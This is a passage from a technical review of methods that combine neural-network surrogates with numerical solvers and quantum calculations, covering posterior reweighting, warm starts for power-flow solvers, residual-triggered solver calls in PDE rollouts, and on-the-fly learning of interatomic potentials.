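| Network, 25 sources and 2.5 times the noise | 6.3 dB |
| Fit to the same poorer data without a network | 6.9 dB |
| Network with correction, same poorer data | 10.4 dB |

The correction reduced the size of the error by about 37%. The corrected image was better than the network's original image from four times as many sources, so the correction must also have repaired errors that the shift did not cause. The correction took five passes through the recordings, about as much computation as the fit without a network. For eight more images with unfamiliar geology, again with 25 sources and stronger noise, the average rose from 5.9 to 9.2 decibels.

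These are good results for modest computation, but the same simplified wave simulator produced the test recordings and guided the correction, so the experiments don't test how the method handles errors in the simulator. Siahkoohi and colleagues also leave open which kinds of shift a simple change of μ and s can handle.

The uncertainty estimates need more caution than the images. The network has already used the recordings to produce its distribution, and the correction then multiplies this distribution by the likelihood of the same recordings, which counts them twice. Importance sampling avoids this by dividing by q. If the network's distribution were exact and the prior nearly flat, the correction would make the spread about 29% too narrow. Siahkoohi and colleagues had no exact posterior to compare against. They confirmed that the spread shrinks with more sources and less noise, but this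 could happen even if every estimate were too narrow.

The method has no measure like the sampling efficiency for detecting failure. An engineer can compare the remaining mismatch with the expected noise, but a good fit does not prove that the estimated uncertainty is right.

### Errors that a high efficiency can hide

Reweighting can use only the samples the network generates. Suppose two separate groups of causes explain a recording equally well, and the network models one perfectly but misses the other. All the weights are then equal and the efficiency is 100%, although half of the answer is missing. The estimated evidence is half its true value, but detecting this error requires another method for comparison.

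A very low density is almost as bad as none. If the network draws from the second group once in a million samples, a run of 100,000 samples will contain none from that group about 90% of the time, and the computed efficiency will still be 100%. When a run does include one sample from that group, it has a million times the weight of any other sample, and the efficiency drops to about 0.001%.

Dax and colleagues expect the training loss to prevent such gaps, but the loss is an average over simulated recordings and guarantees little about a real recording that differs from them. They found that the network occasionally undersamples parts of the parameter range on real data. They recommend checking whether the evidence settles as the number of samples grows. For one merger with a detector glitch, the evidence did not settle, and the efficiency approached zero as they added samples.

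A more direct protection is to draw some samples without relying on the network. *Simulation-based inference for gravitational-wave cosmology* (2026), which studies waves from the early universe, draws 60% of its samples from the network, 30% from a widened version of it and 10% uniformly from the whole prior range. If the network misses a region that fills 0.1% of that range, about 10 of every 100,000 samples will still fall inside it. This works less well with many parameters, because a region that covers a tenth of the range in each of 15 parameters fills only 10⁻¹⁵ of the prior range, and uniform sampling would almost certainly miss it.

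Simulation can also be used to check whether a network is overconfident, without the need to calculate a likelihood. Crisostomi, Dey and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Posterior Estimation with guaranteed exact coverage*, simulated recordings with known causes and counted how often the network's probability regions contained the true cause. They then resized the regions to contain it as often as intended. This took five million simulated inferences, each lasting less than a second. They applied this method to the signal produced as the new black hole settled after the first detected merger. Astronomers disagree about whether that signal contains a second tone. The network's 95% region excluded a signal without that tone before calibration but not afterwards. The calibration depends on realistic simulated signals and noise.

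Neither reweighting nor calibration by simulation can detect or correct an error in the signal model, because both rely on the same model that produced the training data. Suppose a real beam bends 10% more than the simulator predicts, and someone measures a deflection of 27 with a standard error of 0.2. A well-trained network and the likelihood will both give a length of 3.000 ± 0.007, with an efficiency near 100%, but the real length is 2.906, almost 13 standard errors away.

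A wrong model sometimes lowers the efficiency, because the recording contains a pattern that was absent from the network's training data. But a change in the parameters can also imitate the missing physics. *Identifying lensed gravitational waves with physics-informed posterior learning* (Sun, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites GW231123, an event that researchers have interpreted both as overlapping signals and as a lensed signal. An analysis that allows only one of these explanations can return precise masses even if the other is true. Comparing the evidence for both would help, provided one of them is correct.

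## Handing the problem back to a numerical solver

A numerical solver can start from a network's answer and compute a better one, whereas importance sampling can only reweight answers the network has already generated. For a single problem, the solver iterates from the network's prediction until it meets its own tolerance. In a rollout, the solver replaces the network for some of the time steps, and then the network resumes. In both cases, the time spent running the solver limits the time saved.

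### Starting a solver from a prediction

Many solvers begin with a guess, improve it repeatedly and stop when another pass changes it by less than a set tolerance. Using a learned model's prediction as the guess is called a warm start. The stopping test is the same wherever the guess came from, so if the solver converges to the right solution, a poor prediction makes it take longer without making the result less accurate.

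In *WARP*, a study of warm starts for power grids, Suri, Hilmarsson and Bose (2026) found by accident that a solver can remove the differences between two networks' predictions. They wanted to pass the predictions to a program that finds the cheapest way to run a grid. To get around a software fault, they first ran a separate solver from each prediction and passed on its result. The program then took the same number of iterations for both networks in every test case, because the solver had already brought both predictions to the same solution.

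The time saved is often modest. Suppose the default starting guess has a relative error of 100%, the tolerance is 10⁻⁶, and each pass multiplies the error by the same factor. The solver must reduce the error by six powers of ten. Starting from a surrogate's prediction with a 1% error leaves only four, which saves a third of the passes and makes the calculation at most 1.5 times as fast. The saving can be smaller because simple iterative solvers are slowest at removing broad, smooth errors, which may be the ones the surrogate leaves.

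### Newton's method and voltage collapse

Newton's method needs far fewer iterations, but it is more sensitive to the starting point. Grid engineers use it for the power flow problem, which is to find the voltage at every bus, a point where lines, generators or loads meet. On an alternating-current grid each voltage has a magnitude and an angle. Let x hold the unknown magnitudes and angles, and let g(x) hold the imbalance between the power specified at each bus and the power that the lines would carry away at those voltages. The solver looks for g(x) = 0 by repeating

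x ← x − J⁻¹g(x)

where the matrix J, the Jacobian, contains the slope of every imbalance with respect to every unknown. Each step replaces g with its tangent at x and moves to the point where the tangent is zero. The usual first guess, called a flat start, sets every magnitude to 1 and every angle to 0.

A direct-current circuit is simple enough to follow by hand. A source at voltage 1 supplies a device through a wire of resistance 1. If the voltage at the device is V, a current of 1 − V flows and the device receives the power V(1 − V), which can't exceed 0.25. To deliver a power P, Newton's method solves V² − V + P = 0. If a guess V is off by e, the next guess is off by

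e²/(2V − 1)

For P = 0.16, the solution is V = 0.8. When the iteration starts at V = 1, the error falls from 0.2 to 0.04, 0.0024 and then 0.000009. For P = 0.2499, close to the maximum, the solution is V = 0.51, where the denominator is only 0.02. The error roughly halves at each of the first few steps, from 0.49 to 0.24, 0.12 and 0.053, and takes eight iterations to fall below 10⁻⁶, compared with four for P = 0.16.

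The circuit has a second solution with a lower voltage and a higher current, which for P = 0.2499 lies at V = 0.49. A start 0.015 above the intended solution converges to 0.51, but a start 0.015 below it converges to 0.49. For P = 0.16, a start 0.015 off in either direction comes within 0.0004 of the right answer after one step. The same prediction error can therefore be harmless under ordinary load but lead to the wrong solution near the maximum. Convergence shows that the answer satisfies the equations, but the user must still check that it is the intended solution.

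The circuit has no solution above P = 0.25. The equivalent on a real grid is voltage collapse, in which voltages sink as the load grows until the power flow equations have no solution. As the grid approaches collapse, the smallest factor by which J stretches a vector shrinks towards zero, as 2V − 1 does in the circuit. Newton steps along the corresponding direction become very large and can move the calculation far from the solution.

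### The direction of the starting error

With thousands of unknowns, an error can point in many more directions than up or down. Write it as ρv, where ρ is its size and v its direction. For small errors, the size after one Newton step is approximately

‖½J⁻¹H[v, v]‖ · ρ²

where H[v, v] measures how strongly the imbalances curve along v. Two predictions at the same distance from the solution can therefore need different numbers of iterations. A network trained to minimise that distance has no reason to prefer the better one.

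Bose, Hilmarsson and Suri (2026), in *Newton's Lantern*, tested this on a standard 14-bus grid. They kept the size of the starting error at 0.05 and varied only its direction. The number of iterations changed with the direction and closely followed a quantity they had calculated from the formula. They also state a theorem that gives a minimum number of iterations for each direction. But the printed proof reverses an inequality near the end, and without that reversal the argument gives a maximum, so the experiment supports their method better than the theorem does.

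Bose and colleagues train a network to reduce the number of solver iterations directly. They train it first on ordinary grid conditions and then on cases close to collapse. For each case close to collapse, the network proposes a group of slightly different starting points. A second network, trained on the results of real Newton runs, estimates how many iterations each one would need, and the training algorithm makes the first network more likely to propose those that beat the group average. Periodically, they run the real solver on separate cases and keep the version of the network that needs the fewest iterations.

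They tested the result on 30 cases near collapse for each of three grids. The table gives the mean number of iterations over the cases that converged. All 30 converged unless the table shows otherwise.

| Starting point | 118 buses | 500 buses | 2,000 buses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat start | 18.50 | 15.20 | none converged |
| Angles from a linear approximation | 17.97 | 15.77 | none converged |
| Network trained to predict the solution | 17.43 | 15.00 (27 of 30) | 14.87 |
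| Network trained on real iteration counts | 17.53 | 15.17 (29 of 30) | 14.67 |
| Newton's Lantern | 17.43 | 15.00 | 14.03 |

Newton's Lantern is the only method that solved all 90 cases, but its advantage on the two smaller grids is slight because a flat start also solved every case there and needed at most about one more iteration. On the 500-bus grid, the two networks differed by three cases out of 30, which could be due to chance.

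The evidence for learned starts is much stronger on the 2,000-bus grid, where both standard starts failed every time. But starts from the network trained only to predict the solution also worked in all 30 cases, so most of the benefit near collapse came from using a learned start at all. Training on iteration counts saved another 0.84 iterations, or about 6%.

Results on the same grid show that a start's distance from the solution can be a misleading guide to whether the solver will converge. The starts from the linear approximation were the closest, at an average distance of 38, but none converged, while Newton's Lantern's starts were 55 away and all converged.

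### An optimiser needs more than the answer

Optimal power flow asks for the cheapest generator settings that keep the grid within its limits. Programs often solve it with an interior-point method, which adds a penalty that rises steeply near each limit, then gradually weakens it. The cheapest settings usually lie on some of the limits, where this penalty is infinite, so the exact answer can be a bad starting point for the solver.

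Suri and colleagues showed this on the 118-bus grid by giving the solver parts of the true solution. Besides the settings, an interior-point method tracks a multiplier for each constraint, which measures how much the cost would change if the constraint moved slightly. The multiplier is zero for a limit that does not restrict the solution.

| What the solver receives at the start | Mean iterations |
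|---|---|
| Its default, the midpoint between the limits | 22.6 |
| The exact optimal settings | 23.7 |
| Settings and multipliers of the power-balance equations | 12.4 |
| The same, with multipliers of the limits | 4.7 |
| The same, with the final strength of the penalty | 3.3 |

With the multipliers at their ordinary starting values, even the exact settings made the solver diverge. The solver needed 21.1 iterations when a network predicted only the settings, and 5.4 when the same type of network was trained to predict everything in the last row. Earlier studies reported savings of 30–46% from predicted settings alone, but Suri and colleagues point out that these studies used a flat start for comparison, which is a worse guess than the solver's default. In their own tests of a second interior-point solver, none of the predicted settings beat that default.

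These results come from one grid. Suri and colleagues also ran 20 tests, each with a single power line removed. The network returned a prediction each time without retraining, but they do not report how many iterations the solver then needed, so it is unclear how well the warm starts work when the grid changes.

When several settings cost nearly the same, one predicted answer may not be enough. *FMOPF* (Huang, 2026) trains a generative model to propose many settings for the same load and refines each with Newton's method. Huang reports lower power-flow errors after refinement than with a network that makes a single prediction, by a factor of up to 3.6 on a 300-bus grid. This advantage matters mainly if refinement stops early or fails, because a solver that reaches its tolerance is accurate enough from either starting point.

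### Falling back on a standard step

Since a learned start can prevent convergence, a program needs a rule for abandoning it. The simplest rule is to restart from a standard starting point if the solver hasn't converged within a set number of iterations. On the 500-bus grid, the solver failed to converge in three of 30 cases when started from the output of the network trained to predict the solution. Bose and colleagues allowed up to 1,000 iterations, so those failures raised the average from 15 iterations to 113.5. With a limit of 30 and a flat start as the fallback, the average would be about 18, assuming every successful run finishes within the limit.

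That is still more than the 15.2 iterations a flat start needs. The fallback limits the damage from a bad prediction, but it can't make an unhelpful network worth using. The fallback method must also work on the grid in question, and a flat start would have been useless on the 2,000-bus grid. Continuation is a better choice there. It solves the grid for a lighter load, then raises the load in small steps, starting each solve from the previous solution.

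Some methods use a network to modify individual solver steps, and for these the program can apply a test at every step. It accepts the learned step from x to x′ only if

‖g(x′)‖ ≤ 0.9 · ‖g(x)‖

and otherwise takes an ordinary Newton step, shortening it if necessary until the imbalance falls. The test requires only one evaluation of the equations. Because each accepted learned step removes at least 10% of the imbalance, at most 132 of them can occur before it has fallen by a factor of a million. A faulty network can waste some time but can't keep the solver running indefinitely.

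In the circuit with P = 0.16, the imbalance at V = 1 is 0.16. If the network proposes V = 1.5, the imbalance rises to 0.91, so the program rejects the proposal and takes the Newton step from V = 1 to V = 0.84 instead. If the network proposes V = 0.4, the program accepts it because the imbalance is only 0.08, but the solver then converges to the low-voltage solution at V = 0.2. The program therefore also needs to check the solution itself, for example against a minimum voltage.

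Choosing a start for its low imbalance is no safer. On the 500-bus grid, the average imbalance was 1.4 for the network trained to predict the solution and 7.6 for the flat start, yet only the flat start led to convergence in all 30 cases. If processors are available, the solver can run from both starts at once and keep the first acceptable answer.

### Alternating between network and solver

A rollout has no single solution to iterate towards. Having the solver redo every time step to its own tolerance would lose much of the network's speed. The alternative is to use the network for most steps and call the solver when the error has probably grown too large.

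Roy, Nayak and Goswami (2025), in *ANCHOR*, base this decision on the residual. At each step, their program does the following:

1. The network advances the predicted field by one time step.
2. The program computes the size of the residual and divides it by the size of the field, which gives r̂.
3. It updates a running average: η ← a·r̂ + (1 − a)·η.
4. If η exceeds a threshold, the solver takes over for a fixed number of steps, for example 10. Then the network continues from the solver's last state.

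Unlike a single residual, the average also reflects earlier steps, and a smaller a gives those steps more weight. At a = 0.1, a residual from seven steps ago has less than half the weight of the newest. In the fluid-flow test, a is 0.001 and the whole rollout has 150 steps, so even the oldest residual has 86% of the newest one's weight, and η is almost a running total of the residuals.

The threshold decreases with time t:

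threshold = u₀ · e^(−γt) · e^(−u₀)

where u₀ is the largest absolute value in the initial field and γ sets the rate of decrease. Roy and colleagues study systems whose solutions fade over time, and they found that with a fixed threshold the alarm came too late in the rollout. Raising γ leads to more solver calls and smaller errors. In one of their phase-field tests, going from γ = 1 to γ = 20 raised the number of calls from one to eight, and the reduction in peak error from 13% to 57%.

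A phase-field model describes how a mixture separates, for instance in an alloy, using a field whose value shows which material occupies each point. Earlier hybrids, including one for such two-phase structures, called the solver after a fixed number of network steps. Roy and colleagues tested their rule on two phase-field equations, Allen–Cahn and Cahn–Hilliard, as well as on heat conduction and several flows. The networks had trained on only the first third to two thirds of the time span, so the later part of each rollout was outside their training range. The table shows the correlation between η and the true error in one test case per equation, and computing times for one case:

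| Equation | Correlation | Solver alone | Network alone | Combined | Speed-up over solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burgers (simplified flow), 1D | 0.991 | 0.15 s | 0.05 s | 0.22 s | 0.7 |
| Burgers, 2D | 0.990 | 7.86 s | 0.14 s | 4.84 s | 1.6 |
| Allen–Cahn, 2D | 0.994 | 3.22 s | 0.08 s | 1.04 s | 3.1 |
| Cahn–Hilliard, 2D | 0.986 | 12.4 s | 0.38 s | 8.87 s | 1.4 |
| Navier–Stokes (fluid flow), 2D | 0.985 | 1,488 s | 0.9 s | 817 s | 1.8 |
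| Heat conduction, 3D | 0.987 | 2.74 s | 0.18 s | 1.08 s | 2.5 |

The extra time reduced the peak error by roughly 80% for the two-dimensional Burgers equation, 55% for heat conduction and 33% for Allen–Cahn, compared with the network alone.

The correlations are less impressive than they look, because any two quantities that rise steadily are highly correlated. For example, the correlation between t and t² over the interval from 0 to 1 is 0.97. The running average's advantage over the alternatives is better evidence. For one Burgers rollout, its correlation was 0.997, compared with 0.910 for the normalised residual at each step and 0.744 for the raw residual. Both of these residuals fell at first while the error was already growing.

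An estimate can also correlate perfectly with the error and still be ten times too small, so the threshold needs calibrating against known errors, as with any residual alarm. The parameter a needs the same calibration. In the Cahn–Hilliard test, raising a from 0.001 to 0.1 lowered the correlation from 0.984 to 0.786. Roy and colleagues chose both a and γ by trial and error.

### The limit on speed

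Even a network that takes no time at all can't make such a hybrid arbitrarily fast. Suppose the solver handles a fraction f of the steps. Take the time for one solver step as 1, let q be the time for a network step, and let s be the average time per step for computing the residual and switching between programs. The speed-up over the solver alone is

1 / (f + (1 − f)·q + s)

Since q and s can't be negative, this never exceeds 1/f. The same argument gives Amdahl's law, which describes the limit on the gain from speeding up only part of a program.

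| Share of steps taken by the solver | Highest possible speed-up |
|---|---|
| 55% | 1.8 |
| 30% | 3.3 |
| 10% | 10 |
| 1% | 100 |

In the Navier–Stokes test, the network alone was about 1,660 times faster than the solver, but the combination of the two was only 1.8 times faster. Roy and colleagues do not state what share of the steps the solver ran in that test. If a solver step took equally long in both runs, the share was at most 55%. A faster network would barely have shortened the combined run, since a complete network rollout took less than one of its 817 seconds. A larger speed-up would require the solver to run less often or take less time per step.

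For the one-dimensional Burgers equation, q is about a third because the solver is so fast. The hybrid run took longer than a full solver run, a full network run and all the error estimates, which total 0.21 seconds, so switching must also have taken time. In a second test case, the hybrid was also slower than the solver, but by only 4%. There is no reason to use a hybrid when the solver alone is faster.

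Roy and colleagues argue that under distribution shift, unfamiliar cases will produce larger residuals and so trigger more solver calls, which puts the effort where the network is least reliable. This is the right response, but it raises f, so the limit allows less speedup in the cases the network was trained for least. If the solver ends up handling every step, the residual checks make the hybrid slower than the solver alone.

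### Learning when to call the simulator

Since solver calls are expensive, it is worth choosing their timing well. Srikishan, O'Malley and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Knowledge Guided Correction for Improved Neural Surrogate Rollout*, trained a second network to make this choice. Their system, HyPER, looks at the predicted field and the time, and selects either the surrogate or the simulator for the next step. Reinforcement learning rewards it for a small error and subtracts a penalty:

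| share of steps that call the simulator − λ |

The user sets λ, the intended share of steps that call the simulator. Another term in the training objective compares HyPER's error with that of a policy that makes the same number of calls at random times. Training requires simulated rollouts with known answers but no gradients from the simulator, so HyPER can work with older programs that do not provide them. HyPER does not compute a residual at inference time.

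The main test follows a cloud of particles rising through a fluid for 20 time steps. With λ set to 0.3, HyPER called the simulator on about 30% of the steps, which limits its speed-up to about 3.3 times. In a second version, fluid could escape through the top of the box during steps 12 to 16. The errors in the table are mean squared errors, and the cumulative figures are their sums over the rollout.

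| Method | Ordinary conditions, cumulative | Changed boundary, cumulative | Changed boundary, last step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network without training on the change | – | 1.840 | 0.362 |
| Network trained on the same conditions | 0.312 | 0.920 | 0.014 |
| Simulator called at random times | 0.186 | 0.865 | 0.149 |
| HyPER | 0.164 | 0.527 | 0.027 |

Under ordinary conditions, HyPER's error was about half that of the plain network. Calling the simulator at random times achieved 85% of this reduction, so most of it came from the calls themselves rather than from their timing. HyPER had a lower cumulative error than random calling in only 57% of the rollouts. ANCHOR's evaluation has no comparison with the same number of calls at random or regular times, so it is unknown how much its alarm contributes beyond the calls themselves.

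Timing mattered much more when the boundary changed. HyPER beat calling the simulator at random in about 80% of these rollouts and reduced the cumulative error by 39%. But Srikishan and colleagues had trained the decision network on 400 rollouts with the same change at the same steps, and the network receives the time as an input, so it could have learned to call the simulator around step 12 without detecting anything unusual in the flow. A test with the change at an unfamiliar time would show whether it did. HyPER's surrogate was never trained on the change, so the result does show that a system can handle new conditions without retraining its surrogate, provided the simulator includes those conditions.

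The plain network retrained on the new conditions had a larger cumulative error than HyPER but about half HyPER's error at the last step. Retraining may be the better choice if an engineer needs just the final state and expects the same change in conditions to recur many times.

Srikishan and colleagues also compare methods by error divided by computing time, where lower is better. This measure is misleading because a method that took twice as long to reach the same error would score twice as well. A fairer comparison would show the error each method reaches within a given time.

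The simulator also needs a complete state to take over from the network. The surrogate in the particle test predicts only the concentration, while the simulator needs the fluid's velocity as well. The published algorithm passes the predicted concentration to the simulator but does not specify where the velocity comes from after a network step. In an engineering application, the network would have to predict every quantity the simulator needs, or the program would have to reconstruct the missing ones.

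### What a few solver steps can repair

When the solver takes over in a rollout, it starts from the network's state, including its errors. It adds almost no error of its own, but whether the existing error shrinks depends on the physics.

In a dissipative system, such as heat spreading through a solid, differences between two states tend to fade. Roy and colleagues analyse this for heat conduction along a one-dimensional ring of length L with diffusivity α. Let e be the size of the error apart from any error in the average temperature, and let ε be the largest error the network makes in the rate of change. While the network runs with time step Δt,

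e_new ≤ (1 − λΔt)·e + ε·Δt, where λ = 4π²α/L²

The error can't grow beyond ε/λ, the level at which the network adds error as fast as the heat flow removes it. While the solver runs, the last term is zero, and each step multiplies the remaining error by at most 1 − λΔt.

A block of solver steps shrinks fine-scale errors more than broad ones. For α = 0.01, L = 1 and Δt = 0.01, ten steps reduce the broadest temperature variation in the error by only 4%, but reduce a variation ten times finer by about 98%. An error in the average temperature does not shrink, because heat flow redistributes heat without removing any. If the network makes the whole ring slightly too warm at every step, the solver will preserve the excess. The proof therefore bounds only the part of the error that varies from place to place, and the average can still drift.

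For the nonlinear equations, the evidence that the error stays bounded comes from experiments, and whether it does depends on the network. Roy and colleagues' main networks predict the rate of change, and a standard integration formula uses it to compute the next state. When they used networks that predict the next state directly, solver calls reduced the error but did not stop it from growing over long rollouts.

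The Cahn–Hilliard test gives some idea of what happens when errors do not simply fade. At first the mixture separates, and small differences can grow into different patterns of the two materials. Later, diffusion dominates, and solver calls lowered the error much more in this stage than during separation.

In a chaotic system, such as the weather that Cai and Lin studied, existing errors keep growing even after a solver takes over from the network. The solver only stops the network from adding new ones. If the system multiplies an error by 1.05 per step, the error is 63% larger after ten perfect solver steps, whereas a factor of 0.95 would make it 40% smaller. Calling the solver early can delay the loss of accuracy, but running it for longer won't return a wrong state to the true path. Correcting the state requires new information, such as the measurements weather services use to restart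 their forecasts.

Roy and colleagues leave chaotic systems to future work. ANCHOR's threshold would also need to change, because it relies on the solution fading, which may never happen in a chaotic system. For long chaotic rollouts, it may be more realistic to aim for accurate statistics, such as the average flow and the strength of its fluctuations, but a small residual at every step does not guarantee those either.

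## Ordering quantum calculations when an atomic model is unsure

In the fluid examples, the solver repaired a rollout but left the network unchanged, so the network would make the same error next time. Programs that simulate atoms can also retrain the learned model on each result from the trusted calculation. However, they have no quickly computed residual to show when a prediction is wrong.

### Why atoms reach unfamiliar arrangements

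Molecular dynamics computes the motion of atoms in steps of about a femtosecond (10⁻¹⁵ seconds), so simulating a nanosecond takes about a million steps. At each step the program finds the force on every atom and applies Newton's second law. The forces can come from density functional theory (DFT), an approximate quantum-mechanical calculation. DFT serves as the reference here, although *Errors that matter* (Kellner, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) describes its errors as often the main source of disagreement with experiment. DFT's computing time grows roughly with the cube of the number of atoms, so few simulations can use it at every step.

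A learned interatomic potential is a surrogate for DFT. It predicts the energy E from the atoms' positions, and the force on atom i is usually the negative gradient, −∂E/∂rᵢ.

Atoms in a warm crystal may vibrate around the same places for a long time before one jumps to an empty site, a bond breaks or the crystal melts. These rare events are often the reason for running the simulation, and they produce arrangements that the training data may lack. As in any rollout, errors also affect later steps. A slightly wrong force can push two atoms closer together than they would get under DFT forces, and the potential then has to predict forces for an arrangement far from its data.

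Covering every arrangement of atoms in advance is impractical. *Active Learning for Interatomic Potentials*, a review by Chepkasov, Shapeev and Kvashnin (2026), gives the example of aluminium, where capturing eight crystal structures took 6,300 DFT calculations. Checking every simulation step with DFT is also impractical, because testing the predicted forces takes as long as computing the correct ones. The program therefore needs another way to decide when DFT is worth running.

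### Learning during the simulation

On-the-fly learning uses the potential's estimated uncertainty as that signal:

1. The potential predicts the forces for the current arrangement and estimates their uncertainty.
2. If the uncertainty is below a threshold, the atoms move under the predicted forces and the program returns to step 1.
3. Otherwise the simulation pauses while DFT computes the energy and forces for this arrangement. The atoms then move under the DFT forces.
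4. The program adds the DFT result to the training data and updates the potential.
5. The simulation continues with the updated potential.

The idea predates most neural-network potentials. *Ab initio machine learning in chemical compound space* (2020) traces it to 2004, when De Vita and co-workers proposed updating a potential during simulations of up to about 200,000 silicon atoms. A run can start without any data. In *Stability, mechanisms and kinetics of emergence of Au surface reconstructions* (2023), a study of gold surfaces, the first DFT call came immediately because the model had no data on any arrangement of atoms.

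With an unchanged network, the share of steps that need the solver stays about the same for as long as the conditions do, which limits the speed. Updating the network during the simulation can lower that share as data accumulate. However, a bad update affects every later step, and the atoms follow several slightly different potentials in one run. Researchers can avoid the second problem by using the learning run only for training, then starting a new simulation with the final potential. The new simulation has no protection against unfamiliar atomic arrangements unless the uncertainty check stays on.

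### Three measures of uncertainty

A committee is an ensemble of potentials, typically three to eight, whose disagreement serves as the uncertainty estimate. This method works with any kind of model but multiplies the training time.

A Gaussian process predicts forces by comparing a new arrangement with stored ones, and its uncertainty grows as the similarity falls. If there is one stored arrangement and no noise, and the new arrangement's similarity to it is k on a scale from 0 to 1, the remaining variance is 1 − k² of its original value. A similarity of 0.99 leaves 2% of the variance, and a similarity of 0.5 leaves 75%.

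Podryabinkin and Shapeev (2016), in *Active Learning of Linearly Parametrized Interatomic Potentials*, used D-optimality, the criterion that also selected the eight stored cases for test-time adaptation. Suppose the predicted energy is b·θ, where the row b describes an arrangement and θ holds the parameters. The program selects as many training rows as there are parameters, choosing those that give the square matrix A the largest determinant. For a new row b it computes

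c = bA⁻¹ and γ = max |cᵢ|

The number γ is the extrapolation grade. If the potential fits the selected cases exactly, it predicts Σ cᵢEᵢ for the new case, so γ is the largest factor by which the prediction multiplies a stored energy and any error in that energy. A value above 1 means the new case lies outside the range the selected cases span.

The quadratic surrogate for the beam represents each length L by the row (1, L, L²). The best three lengths to store between 1 and 2 are 1, 1.5 and 2. At L = 3, c is (3, −8, 6) and γ is 8. The prediction is 3·1 − 8·3.375 + 6·8 = 24, while the true deflection is 27, so the alarm is justified. But γ, like any distance from the training data, does not measure accuracy. It would stay at or below 1 between the stored lengths even if the true curve had a sharp bend there.

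The threshold sets the number of DFT calls. In a test by Podryabinkin and Shapeev, as reported by Chepkasov and colleagues, raising it from 1 to 11 reduced the calls from 3,712 to 397. The typical force error stayed near 0.015 electronvolts per ångström (eV/Å), but the largest error rose at the highest threshold. Podryabinkin and Shapeev recommended values between 2 and 11.

### The first results

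FLARE, which Jonathan Vandermause and colleagues introduced in *On-the-Fly Active Learning of Interpretable Bayesian Force Fields for Atomistic Rare Events* (2019), uses a Gaussian process and runs DFT when the uncertainty of any force component exceeds a set multiple of the noise level fitted to the data. Its best-known test was on silver iodide, which becomes a fast conductor of silver ions near 420 K. A 15-picosecond learning run on 48 atoms, during which the temperature was raised twice, needed only 39 DFT calculations.

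The finished potential then simulated 10,976 atoms for a nanosecond at each of a series of temperatures. Assuming cubic scaling, a single DFT calculation of that size would take about 12 million times as long as one on 48 atoms. The simulations showed the jump in silver's mobility between 400 and 450 K. They gave an energy barrier to silver's movement of 0.107 eV, compared with 0.114 eV from dynamics run with DFT forces and 0.093 eV from experiment. The potential learned from DFT alone, so its closer match to experiment can only be luck.

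Podryabinkin and Shapeev simulated 128 lithium atoms at the melting temperature for half a microsecond. When they used D-optimality to decide when to run DFT, the simulation needed only about 50 DFT calculations beyond the initial training set and never failed. At one femtosecond per step, that is about one calculation every 10 million steps. For comparison, they also tried running DFT every 100 steps regardless of uncertainty, which took 1,500 additional calculations to extend the time before failure from 15 to 150 picoseconds.

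Their abstract describes the resulting simulation as "completely reliable", but the run shows only that the simulation did not fail, and a simulation can remain stable even when its forces are wrong. Lithium at one temperature also keeps returning to similar atomic arrangements, which suits a method that learns from each new one. A chemical reaction or a spreading crack would probably need more quantum calculations.

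DFT can't handle a whole simulation of thousands of atoms, but often only a small region is unfamiliar to the learned model. To study a dislocation (a line defect) in tungsten, Hodapp and Shapeev cut out neighbourhoods of about 100 atoms with high extrapolation grades and built small repeating cells around them for DFT. According to Chepkasov and colleagues, 20 to 40 such cells were enough to compute the stress that moves the dislocation. The result was 2.29 gigapascals, within the range of earlier DFT estimates (1.71 to 2.8 gigapascals). On-the-fly learning is now built into VASP and CASTEP, two widely used quantum-chemistry packages, according to *Overcoming the Chemical Complexity Bottleneck in on-the-Fly Machine Learned Molecular Dynamics Simulations*.

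### Large pretrained potentials

Many researchers now start from a potential pretrained on a wide range of materials. MACE-MP-0, for example, was trained on more than 1.5 million arrangements of about 150,000 inorganic crystals. Training several such models to form a committee takes a lot of computation, so developers instead attach a small uncertainty estimator to one trained model.

*Towards Out-of-Distribution Uncertainty Quantification for Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials via Pre-Training* (Schmid, Setzer and Scheurer, 2026) tested three of these estimators. One measures the distance from a new case to the nearest training cases in the model's internal features. Another is a small network that predicts the variance of the error. The third, a shallow ensemble, is a committee of models that share all but their final layers. The estimators were trained on crystal data, and the out-of-distribution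 task was to predict how strongly molecules bind to surfaces, using seven datasets.

Rank correlation measures whether predictions with higher uncertainty also have larger errors. It is 1 for a perfect ordering, 0 for no relation and negative when the order tends to be reversed. The smaller setup in the table is MACE-MP-0 with its own training data. The larger is MACE-MPA-0, a related potential trained on several times as much data.

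| Estimator | Correlation on familiar crystals, smaller setup | Same, larger setup | Surface datasets with negative correlation, smaller setup | Same, larger setup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 0.26 | 0.20 | 3 of 7 | 1 of 7 |
| Predicted variance | 0.63 | 0.45 | 4 of 7 | 1 of 7 |
| Shallow ensemble | 0.64 | 0.41 | 4 of 7 | 1 of 7 |

When the correlation is negative, sending the most uncertain cases to DFT is worse than choosing at random. The best correlation on any surface dataset was 0.76, so the estimators sometimes work well, but a user can't tell when without DFT results for the new system. Results on familiar crystals are a poor guide, since the larger setup did worse on them but better on the surfaces. The stated confidence levels were also unreliable. For some estimators, the average gap between the stated level and the actual share of errors covered was more than 35 percentage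 points.

Uncertainty estimates tend to be most useful after a user has already run some DFT on the system of interest. When Schmid and colleagues fine-tuned the estimators on the two hardest datasets, every correlation became positive on molecules left out of the fine-tuning. Zaghen, Zhdanov and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-aware Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials via Learned Functional Perturbations*, reached a correlation of 0.84 with a potential fine-tuned for silica alone. Other groups can't easily check Schmid and colleagues' results because Merck, their employer, has not released the code or data.

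Disagreement within a full committee can also be a poor guide to error. Mehdi, Cho and Isayev (2026), in *Knowing when to trust machine-learned interatomic potentials*, trained four copies of AIMNet2, a potential for molecules, and tested them on 3.76 million new molecules. The correlation between disagreement and error was only 0.229. When they labelled the half of the molecules with the least disagreement reliable, 57.6% of the labels were right, compared with 60% if they had labelled every prediction reliable.

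That comparison is a little unfair to the committee. Because 60% of the predictions were reliable, a rule that labels exactly half of them reliable would score 50% by guessing and at most 90% with perfect ranking. The committee provided some information, but not much. Mehdi and colleagues' alternative, PROBE, is a classifier that takes the potential's internal features as input. It was right for 71.6% of all molecules, and for 93.2% of the 23.9% it classified with the most confidence. Unlike the committee, PROBE was trained on known errors, so it would need new error data if the kind of molecule changed.

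### DFT selection with an error budget

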